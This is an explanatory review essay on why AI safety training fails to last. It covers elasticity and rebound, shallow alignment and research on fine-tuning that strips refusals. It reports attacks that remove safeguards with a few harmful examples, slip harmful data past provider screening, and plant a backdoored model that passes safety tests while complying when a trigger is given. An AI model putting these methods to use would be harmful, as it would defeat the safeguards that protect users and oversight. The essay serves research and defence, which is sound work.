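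They also argue that attackers have an economic advantage because a new jailbreak costs much less than a new defence. They cite a comparison of nine attacks and four defences that found the defences generally ineffective, and note that some 9,000 papers on fooling image classifiers produced no satisfactory long-term defence. They predict that attackers will keep winning until developers adopt more principled designs, ideally with mathematical guarantees. High assurance is expensive even in ordinary software. By their figures, NASA spends about $30 million a year on a 400,000-line program to reach 0.01 bugs per thousand lines, compared with 15 to 50 in average professional code.

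The prediction held up at least until November, when the *International AI Safety Report 2025* update found that attackers were still routinely devising attacks that worked on new models. But Williams-King and colleagues argue from analogies and a few examples, some of which are weak. In one, a small model failed to refuse a request written in a simple encoding, but its answer was nearly nonsense when decoded.

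Their pessimism about security added late is also too general. TLS is a secure layer on top of an internet built without one, and its downgrade marker was also added later. Both depend on a key that the attacker does not have. Safety training has no equivalent, because it is stored in the same weights as the behaviour it is meant to restrain. This seems a better reason for worry than the fact that it was added late.

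### Hard cases

A user who picks an older model from a menu has not caused a downgrade, even if that model refuses less, because the provider chose to offer it. Anthropic, for instance, lets users turn off automatic switching and send a flagged message to a less capable model themselves. Picking an older model does count as a downgrade if the user's employer requires the current version for its own system and the user gets around that rule.

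Withdrawing a faulty update is not a downgrade either. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Three days later, the company began rolling back to an earlier version, which its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* describes as more balanced. So the older policy was the safer one, and the provider restored it deliberately. The episode is also a reason not to delete every old version immediately, since OpenAI needed one to return to.

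Some providers send risky requests to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes automated classifiers that detect dangerous biology requests and pass them from Fable 5 to Opus 5, which could give a malicious user less help. At launch, almost all biology requests to Fable 5 were blocked and switched in this way. Anthropic then refined the classifiers and cut biology-related switches by about 85%. Press coverage called the practice downgrading, which is accurate for capability. But the switch can improve safety, at least for these requests, because a model that knows less can be the safer choice even if it refuses no more often.

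However, the switching mechanism does satisfy the second premise. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so content that the user never typed can trigger a switch. The conversation then stays on the less capable model until the user changes it back. An unwanted switch would count as a downgrade only if the second model also handled the conversation less safely. Opus 4.8, which takes over some cybersecurity requests, has its own safety systems and may block those requests too.

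Suppose a law firm fine-tunes a model on contracts to change how it drafts, and the model starts to help with requests it used to refuse. Nobody attacked the model, and the firm didn't mean to change its refusals. This is an accidental downgrade if the new failures resemble those of the base model, and some other kind of damage if they don't. Whether a downgrade was an accident or an attack matters more for blame than for detection, as with the fallback alert in TLS.

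A compressed copy is the least clear of these cases. Developers often round a model's weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and this can change its behaviour. The result is usually a new, slightly worse version of the intended model that doesn't resemble an earlier one in particular. But rounding can also erase small changes from later training. If safety training moved a weight from 0.412 to 0.418 and the copy stores both values as 0.4, that change is lost. The copy then counts as a downgrade to the extent that its failures match those of the earlier model. Only tests of the copy itself can show this, because it may fail where the full model does well.

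### The routes in the protocol taxonomy

Alashwali and Rasmussen hoped to extend their taxonomy to protocols other than TLS. It also fits AI systems, though loosely. Here, a design flaw is a weakness in the usual way of building models, and an implementation flaw is a fault in one product. A trust-model flaw concerns who controls the weights, the training data or the choice of version. Security is "broken" if the model gives help that its developer trained it to withhold, and "weakened" if a less preferred policy acts but its main safeguards still hold. The last column gives the worst case.

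| Route | Element | Vulnerability | Method | Worst-case damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Weights | Design; also trust model where customers supply the examples | Modification | Broken in all later conversations |
| Restoring earlier weights | Version of the weights | Trust model | Modification | Broken in all later conversations |
| Many-shot prompting | Policy within one conversation | Design | Injection | Broken in that conversation |
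| Shift of persona | Character the model enacts | Design | Injection through a prompt, or modification through training | Broken, for as long as the persona lasts |
| Selection of an older or weaker model | Version of the model | Implementation or trust model | Modification | Weakened if the other model has sound safeguards, otherwise broken |

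## Why earlier behaviour survives safety training

If a finished model refuses harmful requests, its base model's behaviour has at least become rare. But refusals alone cannot show whether safety training erased that behaviour or only suppressed it.

### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to move them back towards their pretraining behaviour. They use "alignment" to mean training a model to behave as people intend, which includes safety training.

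Inverse alignment means returning an aligned model to its earlier behaviour. Suppose a developer aligns a model p₀ on a dataset D_a to get p₁, and someone then trains p₁ on a much smaller dataset D_b to get p₀′. This counts as inverse alignment if p₀′ is within a small distance ε of p₀ on some chosen measure of behaviour. A model is elastic if a simple procedure can achieve this. D_b need not contain anything harmful.

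Elasticity has two parts, resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour during alignment training. Rebound is an aligned model's tendency to return to that behaviour when someone trains it in the opposite direction, and to return faster the more alignment training it has had.

Ji and colleagues derive elasticity by treating a model as a text compressor. A model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits, because a token with predicted probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 takes ten. The compression rate, which is the compressed length divided by the original length, therefore measures how well a model fits a dataset.

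Their theorem involves three datasets: a large one for pretraining (D1), a small one for alignment (D2) and a still smaller one that arrives later (D3). Let k = |D1|/|D2| and l = |D3|/|D2|, and let γ1 and γ2 be the model's compression rates on D1 and D2, adjusted to a common scale. When k is very large and l is very small,

dγ2/dl = Θ(k · dγ1/dl).

The symbol Θ means "proportional to, up to a constant". Ji and colleagues conclude that as D3 grows, the model's fit to the alignment data gets worse about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data.

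For example, suppose k = 1,000, with 10 billion tokens of pretraining data, 10 million of alignment data and 100,000 of later data. If the later data makes the model's compression of the pretraining data worse by 0.0001 bits per token, and the hidden constant is 1, its compression of the alignment data gets worse by about 0.1 bits per token.

The name comes from a comparison with two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, but the stiffer one stretches less. Dataset size corresponds to stiffness, so the model's fit to the larger pretraining dataset barely changes while its fit to the smaller alignment dataset deteriorates.

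### What the theorem assumes

The factor of 1,000 is unreliable because it leaves out a constant, which is about 1/α² in the proof. Here α describes how evenly probability is spread over possible texts, and the proof assumes that α is large. With k = 1,000 and α = 5, the factor falls to about 40.

The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the change. It defines the adjusted rate as a constant minus the compression rate, so a rising value should mean better compression, but the text treats a rising value as worse. Taken literally, the proof implies that the fit to both datasets improves. The ratio between the two rates is the same either way, but only the experiments can support the claim that the fit to the alignment data gets worse.

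A more basic problem is that the theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, so their order doesn't affect the result. But developers train in sequence, and data used late in training can have an influence far beyond its size. In OLMo 3, training on example responses removed most of the base model's unsafe answers, although it used only a small fraction as much data as pretraining.

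Compression also does not measure harm. If a fine-tuned model starts refusing with a curt "No" instead of a polite paragraph, it fits the alignment data much worse but is just as safe. Even if the fit to the alignment data does fall faster, the model may not have come within ε of its base, so the theorem makes inverse alignment plausible but does not prove that it happens.

### Rebound in experiments

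Ji and colleagues tested resistance by fine-tuning three Llama base models on each of three datasets and saving three snapshots during each run. They then trained the snapshots on each other's outputs. Training a later snapshot on an earlier one's outputs produced a lower training error than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though the gaps ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. This is weak evidence that models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour, because the earlier snapshots' outputs may just be easier to predict.

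The rebound experiments are more convincing. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe answers to questions, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but lost their advantage faster and ended up lower. Their higher starting point can't explain why they finished lower. Ji and colleagues attribute the slower decline after the initial drop to resistance, since the models were by then close to their pretraining behaviour.

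Rebound was stronger in larger models. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, the larger ones fell faster at first and more slowly afterwards. A 72-billion-weight Qwen model also rebounded, though Ji and colleagues report this only for film reviews. Rebound was also stronger after more pretraining. Among snapshots of TinyLlama, a small open model, taken after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens, the later ones rebounded more sharply. Snapshots from between 0.1 and 1 trillion tokens followed the same trend on film reviews.

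When Ji and colleagues trained on negative reviews first, the models rebounded from those too, so rebound does not favour bad behaviour. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) reports the same result in a safety setting. Base models trained to behave badly across many subjects lost most of that behaviour after a few steps of retraining on harmless responses. Safe behaviour was just as unstable. Models trained to be safe and then trained on unsafe answers soon returned to their starting level, however long the safety training had lasted.

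Huang and colleagues explain this with a theory of fine-tuning in which two forces act on a model. The driving force comes from the new training data. The rebound force comes from the model's current habits, and in the simplest version of the theory it is

−s · Σpᵢ² + (1 − s) · Σqᵢ².

Here s is the probability that the reply will turn out safe, pᵢ is the probability that token i comes next in a safe reply, and qᵢ is the probability that it comes next in an unsafe one. A negative total pushes the model away from safety.

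Suppose s = 0.9 and unsafe replies are equally likely to continue with any of ten tokens. If safe replies always continue with the same token, the rebound force is −0.9 + 0.01 = −0.89. If safe replies are also spread evenly over ten tokens, the force is only −0.09 + 0.01 = −0.08. The theory therefore predicts that a model taught to refuse in one stock phrase will lose its safety more easily than one taught to refuse in many ways.

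The experiments supported this prediction. Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on four sets of safe responses, ranging from a fixed template to deliberately varied styles. At equal levels of safety, the models trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when the later training data was harmless and unrelated to safety.

Huang and colleagues also report a result that, they note, a spring-like pull towards pretraining cannot explain. They trained models to be safe, reversed the training until the models scored about the same as before, and then trained them to be safe again. Models that had received more safety training in the first round relearned safe behaviour faster in the third. The first round had left a trace that the safety score did not reflect, so a model that behaves like its base again may still differ from it internally. Their own theory covers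 only fine-tuning on limited data. They could not directly measure the two forces it describes, and they do not know whether it holds at industrial scale.

### The first words of a reply

Old behaviour may also survive because safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their safety-trained versions. At each position in a set of harmful replies, it measured how far the two versions' predictions for the next token differed. The difference was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that, a pattern the paper calls shallow safety alignment.

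The probability of a whole harmful reply h to a request x shows why shallow training can look successful:

P(h | x) = P(first token | x) × P(rest | x, first token).

If training pushes the first factor to zero, the harmful reply never appears in ordinary use. But the second factor may still be close to 1, in which case the model would still produce the old behaviour if the first token were already in place.

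On 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained Llama model began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi and colleagues then made the base models, which had no safety training, begin their replies with a refusal. Without that opening, the Llama base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time and the Gemma base model 85.4%. With the most effective opening, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text to continue a refusal once it had begun, so safety training only had to supply the opening.

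Conversely, when the safety-trained Llama model had to continue from the first few tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content in 42% to 57% of cases, depending on how many tokens it was given.

Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training examples. People do not naturally write replies that begin to help with a crime and then refuse, so training data rarely includes them. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason, and *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a related one. Training changes a model most where its predictions are wrong. Once a refusal has begun, the base model already predicts the rest of it well, so training on the later tokens changes the model little.

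Lyu and colleagues prove that if the base model assigns a probability above 1 − ε to the next token, the training signal at that position is at most C√(2ε), where C is a constant. With ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.2C. But the probabilities they measured in two Llama models levelled off closer to 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the limit is C, which is no reduction. They accept that the models satisfy only a softer version of the assumption. The measurements support the general idea, but not the theorem as stated.

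They also found that a reply could turn harmful after a long stretch of refusal, so the opening tokens are not the only weak point. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted markers like those that normally open the assistant's turn into replies, and examined models' internal activity at those points. The further into a harmful reply the marker came, the more clearly the activity there identified the content as harmful. Activity at the model's own words was much less informative. So after shallow training, a model may have the information it needs to stop but not reliably use it.

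### Bypassed features

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for the old behaviour inside a model. They used GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019, and toxic language, which is easier to study than harmful advice. In part of each layer, the model computes

output = Σ mᵢvᵢ.

Each vᵢ is a fixed list of weights that makes certain words more likely, and mᵢ is how strongly the current text activates it. Lee and colleagues found several vᵢ that promoted insults and obscenities.

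Lee and colleagues then trained the model on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations so that it would prefer the harmless ones. Its average toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic vectors had hardly changed, but many tiny adjustments elsewhere had shifted the model's internal activity so that it no longer activated them strongly. The researchers describe the toxic features as bypassed rather than removed. When they made a few of the vectors easier to activate, the score rose back to 0.458.

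*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that shares an author with the earlier work, corrected part of the explanation. The study gave the most toxic neurons (the units that hold these vectors) their post-training activity levels and left everything else alone, in GPT-2 medium and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion weights. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the effect of training, with the highest figure in GPT-2. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons, roughly half of which reduced toxicity while the others increased it, leaving a net reduction.

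Yang and colleagues still found that the weights had barely changed, which is consistent with a bypass. But in the newer models, no small set of neurons accounted for the change. If safety training makes slight changes throughout the model, a developer could not delete the base model's behaviour from any single place.

Both experiments concern toxic wording, and neither tests whether a bypass also explains refusals of dangerous requests.

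### Rare behaviour and long prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked what follows if training makes unwanted behaviour rare without eliminating it. They treat a model's output as a mixture,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one and α is the share of P₋ before anyone enters a prompt. A sentence typical of P₋ increases that component's share, much as a piece of evidence raises the odds of one hypothesis over another. With enough such sentences, P₋ dominates.

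Behaviour gets a score from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good). The bound states that some prompt of

(1/β)(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences will bring the model's average score below γ + ε, where γ is a negative number that P₋ never exceeds on average. It holds under three conditions:

- α is greater than zero.
- P₋ stays at or below γ whatever the prompt.
- Each further sentence from P₋ provides, on average, more than a fixed amount of evidence β that it came from P₋ and not P₊.

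Suppose α is about two in a billion, so that log(1/α) = 20, and take β = 10 and ε = 0.1. The bound is then (20 + 2.3 + 1.4)/10, or about 2.4 sentences. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer adds only 0.7 of a sentence to the bound. If the conditions hold, training therefore gives little protection unless it reduces a behaviour's probability to exactly zero.

These values of α and β are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. They could not extract a real P₋ from a model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly and used that instead. The original model's behaviour deteriorated after about three sentences, close to the prediction. They tested political and personality traits, not dangerous requests.

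The mixture is a harmless assumption, since any probability distribution can be split into two parts. Requiring P₋ to stay bad under every prompt is a much stronger assumption, because it excludes any component that some prompts could return to good behaviour. The bound also does not account for filters and other safeguards around the model. P₋ need not come from pretraining, so the result supports the idea that rare behaviour remains reachable, but not that this behaviour is the base model's.

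Wolf and colleagues also noticed that β was about five times larger in the chat model than in the pretrained one. From this, they conjecture that preference training may make bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and so easier to single out with a prompt.

### The case that safety training can last

Some of this evidence reflects how developers have usually trained models, and they can change those methods. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on replies that began harmfully and then turned into refusals. When made to continue from 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the new version gave harmful content in 4.5% of cases, compared with 57.0% for the original. It also resisted two other kinds of attack better and lost little of its general usefulness. But fine-tuning on harmful examples could still undo its safety, so training a model to refuse partway through a reply does not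 guarantee that this behaviour will survive a change to the weights.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes shallow training as the norm but reports a model trained differently, which assesses the request before deciding whether to answer. This model differs from its untrained version throughout the assessment and most near the decision, after which the difference gradually disappears. The change no longer depends on a stock refusal, but most of the reply after the decision stays the same.

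Developers can also change the behaviour that a model would return to. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested this by adding more text about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data. After identical later training, the resulting model chose misaligned answers 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model pretrained on the unaltered mix. This result fits Ji and colleagues' view that pretraining has a lasting influence, and suggests that developers can use that influence to make good behaviour persist.

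However, a model pretrained on extra text about badly behaved AI also ended up less misaligned than the baselines after later training. This may be because later training can more easily correct a behaviour that the model already represents clearly. Removing bad examples from pretraining is therefore not clearly better than adding good ones.

When a model sees its pretraining data may also matter. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) argues that the last stretch of pretraining affects what later training does to a model, and examines whether it changes how much the model's refusals weaken under the same harmless training. If it does, two models with the same design and safety training could differ in how easily they revert to earlier behaviour.

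In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured reversion more directly. They fine-tuned the safety-trained versions of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 3,000 harmless examples, then compared the resulting models with both the pretrained and the safety-trained originals. The table gives the distance between the models' predictions, where zero means identical predictions. The rows differ in how large an adjustment to the model the chosen examples required.

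| Training examples | Qwen: distance to pretrained | Qwen: distance to safety-trained | Llama: distance to pretrained | Llama: distance to safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest adjustments | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Random selection | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Moderate adjustments | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.06 |

For both Qwen and Llama, training on the examples that required the largest adjustments produced the model closest to the pretrained version and furthest from the safety-trained one, as elasticity predicts. It also damaged safety the most. But after training on random examples, Qwen was closer to its pretrained version, while Llama remained much closer to its safety-trained version. This difference may partly reflect how far apart each model's pretrained and safety-trained versions were to begin with.

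Bach and colleagues also checked whether the most demanding examples pushed the weights themselves back towards their pretrained values. They found a modest tendency in parts of the final layer (correlations between 0.18 and 0.41) and none in the middle layers. A pull towards pretraining therefore seems to explain some of the damage from fine-tuning, but its strength depends on the model and the examples.

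## Fine-tuning that removes safety training

If customers can retrain a model, its safety training has to survive whatever they train it on. Two research groups tested this in 2023 and found a weakness. The models they used are long out of date, but later tests on much stronger models found the same weakness.

### The experiments of 2023

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosted and let customers fine-tune, and Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies prohibit, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5, so it does not count answers that helped only a little.

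| Further training | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama-2, before | Llama-2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ between rows because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than 20 cents and raised the number of fully harmful answers from about 6 to 293 out of 330. None of the training examples appeared in the test, so the model had learned to comply with harmful requests in general rather than just memorising a few bad answers.

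The last two rows matter more for ordinary businesses. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday requests with good answers. The mathematics of fine-tuning shows why even these can do damage. Training looks for the change Δθ to the weights θ that minimises

−Σ log P(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

where uᵢ is the request in example i, sᵢ the standing instructions and aᵢ the answer the customer wants. Every term rewards the model for giving the answer in the example. If no example is a refusal, nothing in the sum rewards the model for keeping its refusals, and they survive only if the change happens to leave them alone. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may simply forget its safety training, or that training it to be more helpful may work against its caution. Their experiments do not separate the two.

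Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened safety unevenly. With every harmless dataset, both models did consistently worse on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other categories. A company that spot-checks its tuned model with a few requests about violence could therefore miss most of the change.

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) extended the attack to eight open models from five organisations, with 7 to 13 billion parameters each. Fine-tuning the models on a hundred harmful examples, which took about an hour on one GPU, was enough to undo their safety training. Although every example was a single exchange in English, the altered models also complied with kinds of harmful request that the examples did not cover, in longer conversations, and in other languages such as French and Chinese. They still answered ordinary questions properly.

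Larger models can also lose their safety training this way. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists several follow-up experiments, including one that removed the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for under $200 of computing.

### Tests since 2025

By early 2025, providers had had more than a year to respond. In *Illusory Safety* (2025), Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then let customers fine-tune: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also tested an open model with 70 billion weights from DeepSeek's R1 family. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which checks whether a model refuses and, if it doesn't, how specific and convincing its help is. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every request and the highest harmfulness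 score was 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80% and rarely refused.

Automatic scores like these can overstate the danger because, on their own, they don't show whether an altered model is dangerous or just willing to answer. One altered version of the DeepSeek model scored over 93%, but when Murphy and colleagues read its answers, they found it had stopped reasoning and its answers had become much worse. They also read the output of the version behind their main result and found that it typically did give detailed answers.

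In *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (January 2026) reported that 16 models, including hosted GPT and Gemini models, became much less safe after being deliberately trained on harmless data.

The following month Microsoft reported that a single training prompt had reliably undone the safety training of 15 open models with 7 to 20 billion weights. Developers normally use the same training method to make models better behaved, but it works by rewarding some answers over others, so it can also make models less safe. The prompt was fairly mild and mentioned no violence or illegal activity, yet OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B became more vulnerable in every category of SORRY-Bench, one of the test sets that Latif and colleagues used on OLMo 3. According to Microsoft, such small amounts of data can change a model's safety without making it less useful.

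Although the training used a single prompt, the model learned from many of its own attempts to answer it. The finding still casts doubt on limiting how many harmful examples a customer can upload as a way to stop misuse. Safety training does reduce harmful output in many real products, as Microsoft noted, but it can fail when someone retrains the model.

### A developer attacks its own model

Developers of open-weight models have usually estimated the risk of a release by reporting how often the model refuses harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this measures only the version the developer releases, and an attacker will use a different one. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, the researchers therefore built the most dangerous version of it they could and measured that instead.

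They assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss substantially but could not build such a model from scratch. In that role, they first trained away the model's refusals. They then used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods to make it as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. Finally, they compared the results with models that were already available, because a dangerous ability adds less risk if people can already get a free model with the same ability online.

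Fine-tuning reduced the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests to near 0% without lowering its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On a written test about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline.

In biology, the altered model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of four internal tests and did worse on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran its own tests and found that the altered model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

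The cybersecurity training changed very little. The model did slightly better on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing its refusals could not help, and most of its failures came from poor planning and clumsy use of tools. Removing safety training makes a model's existing abilities available, and gpt-oss had little ability in this area.

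These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the model, but how far they can support such a decision is open to dispute. Wallace and colleagues gave the hostile training only to gpt-oss, not to the rival open models, so they probably underestimated what those rivals could do and made gpt-oss look like a larger step than it was. They may also have underestimated what gpt-oss itself could do. Their training data was fairly small, their software tools were basic, and they did not try retraining the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its pretraining data, so a real attacker with more time could do better.

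Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in comparing each release with the models already available. Each new open model could be only slightly more dangerous than the last, and a long enough series would still reach a dangerous level. A developer needs an absolute limit as well. It also helps if someone other than the developer checks the results, as SecureBio did for some of these.

The reassuring findings about cybersecurity soon stopped being true of open models. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Z.AI, which co-wrote Concordia AI's risk framework, developed the model. In simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.AI, but they also cite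 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

So the method is still current, even though the conclusion about gpt-oss is out of date. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats testing under malicious fine-tuning as a requirement for any worst-case assessment of an open-weight model. Such a test can reveal more when the model is more capable.

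### Accidents

An honest customer may not notice that fine-tuning has weakened a model's refusals. Qi and colleagues give the example of a tutor for teenagers whose maker trusts the original model's safety training and does not check the fine-tuned version. The tutor may teach well, and the weakness shows only when a pupil asks for something dangerous.

One remedy is to mix examples of refusals into the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 of them to the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of fully harmful answers after fine-tuning fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 it was 22.1%, still about four times the rate before fine-tuning. Following the developer's recommended training settings also helped, since more aggressive ones generally did more damage to Llama-2's safety.

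Microsoft advises teams to run safety tests alongside their usual capability tests whenever they adapt a model. This is probably the most useful precaution for an honest customer, who has no reason to hide anything from the tests. The tests take little effort compared with the harm they can prevent, but they need to cover many kinds of harm.

### Misuse of a hosted fine-tuning service

A dishonest customer will try to get around the same precautions, so the provider has to take them. The provider can screen the training data, test the tuned model, and monitor its answers once it is in use.

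Screening of fine-tuning data worked poorly in 2023. Qi and colleagues ran their 100 harmful examples through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers. A second tool flagged 4% of the requests and 17% of the answers, and a third flagged 6% and 27%. OpenAI's screening for its fine-tuning service stopped none of the examples. GPT-4, acting as a judge, flagged all 100, so screening could already have been much better.

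But even GPT-4 flagged none of another ten examples, which contained nothing explicitly harmful. Fine-tuning on them still raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of fully harmful answers from 0% to 87.3%. Screening also requires the provider to read customers' data, which may be confidential. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publication, and the company may have tightened its checks since. In 2025, though, Murphy and colleagues still got harmful examples past the screening at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google did not block such data before training.

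Providers can also add their own safety examples to a customer's data. This worked better against the attacks than against the accidental damage from Alpaca. Adding 100 safety examples to the 100 harmful ones cut the rate from 91.8% to 23.0%, and adding ten to the ten inexplicit examples cut it from 87.3% to 13.0%. A provider could also test models before they go online and reject many of the remaining bad ones.

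A customer who expects the test can train a model to pass it. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a backdoor. On the standard test, it gave fully harmful answers 4.2% of the time, not far above the original model's 1.8%. When the hidden trigger was added to each request, it did so 63.3% of the time. A clean test result is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning did not remove safety training by accident, but weak evidence that the customer did not remove it deliberately.

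Filtering a model's output avoids part of this problem, because the filter can catch a harmful answer however the model came to give it. Murphy and colleagues thought that a simple output filter would have protected the closed models against every attack they used, and complained that developers barely seemed to be trying. They did not expect such a filter to stop more sophisticated attackers, but those attackers would still have to get past a safeguard that their training data cannot change.

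### Altered copies of open models

Someone who downloads a model's weights faces none of these obstacles. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that they can also trivially switch off any filter that comes with the weights. Most people don't have to do the retraining themselves, because others have already shared retrained models.

The company 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for models whose safeguards someone had deliberately removed, by fine-tuning or by editing the model directly. Its *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 originals published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 compressed copies, most small enough to run on a home computer. These are counts of repositories, the site's folders for sharing files, so the number of distinct models is lower. An AI classifier sorted the repositories, which probably introduced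 some errors.

Compressed copies make altered models hard to withdraw. Each original had 2.4 such copies on average, often under other people's accounts or on other sites, so deleting the original leaves the model available. People published about 89 originals a month until a tool that automates the removal of safeguards appeared in late 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after that.

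The number of applications built on these models had started to climb in mid-2025, when a popular service made them easy to install. 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. General chatbots made up 37%, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing software made up 16% each. At least 110 projects mentioned the messaging service Telegram, where people without technical skills can use an altered model by chatting with a bot. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The rest could be used for good or bad purposes.

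*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed. The number had not necessarily fallen since March, because 10a Labs searched more widely and counted everything published over two years, including repositories that have since disappeared.

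Hugging Face forbids models designed to break into systems or write malicious code. A model without safeguards does not obviously break that rule, since its maker may not have designed it for either purpose. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks. Similar models stayed up, and Hugging Face did not explain to Stokel-Walker why it had removed only that one.

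People who make altered models defend them as neutral tools. The developer of one removal program told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing else. This defense has some merit. Hugging Face's own investigators needed a less restricted model after the break-in of summer 2026, and software that sorts legal or medical documents can fail if the model refuses to process their contents.

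Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, conceded to Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he objected to giving the altered models to everyone else, without restriction and on a mass scale. That seems the better argument for moderating such platforms. Takedowns will not stop a capable group, but they could make altered models harder to find for the many more people who would not remove the safeguards themselves.

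### Return or selective loss

Elasticity predicts that further training moves a model back towards its pretraining behaviour. If that were the whole explanation, an altered model should resemble its base model in other ways, such as following instructions less well and rambling.

Fine-tuning that removes safety training mostly doesn't return a model to its pretrained state. Yang and colleagues chose finished models for their attack because base models follow instructions poorly, and the altered models kept the ability to follow instructions. OpenAI's non-refusing version of gpt-oss kept its reasoning ability. These models lost their refusals but kept most of what else they learned after pretraining.

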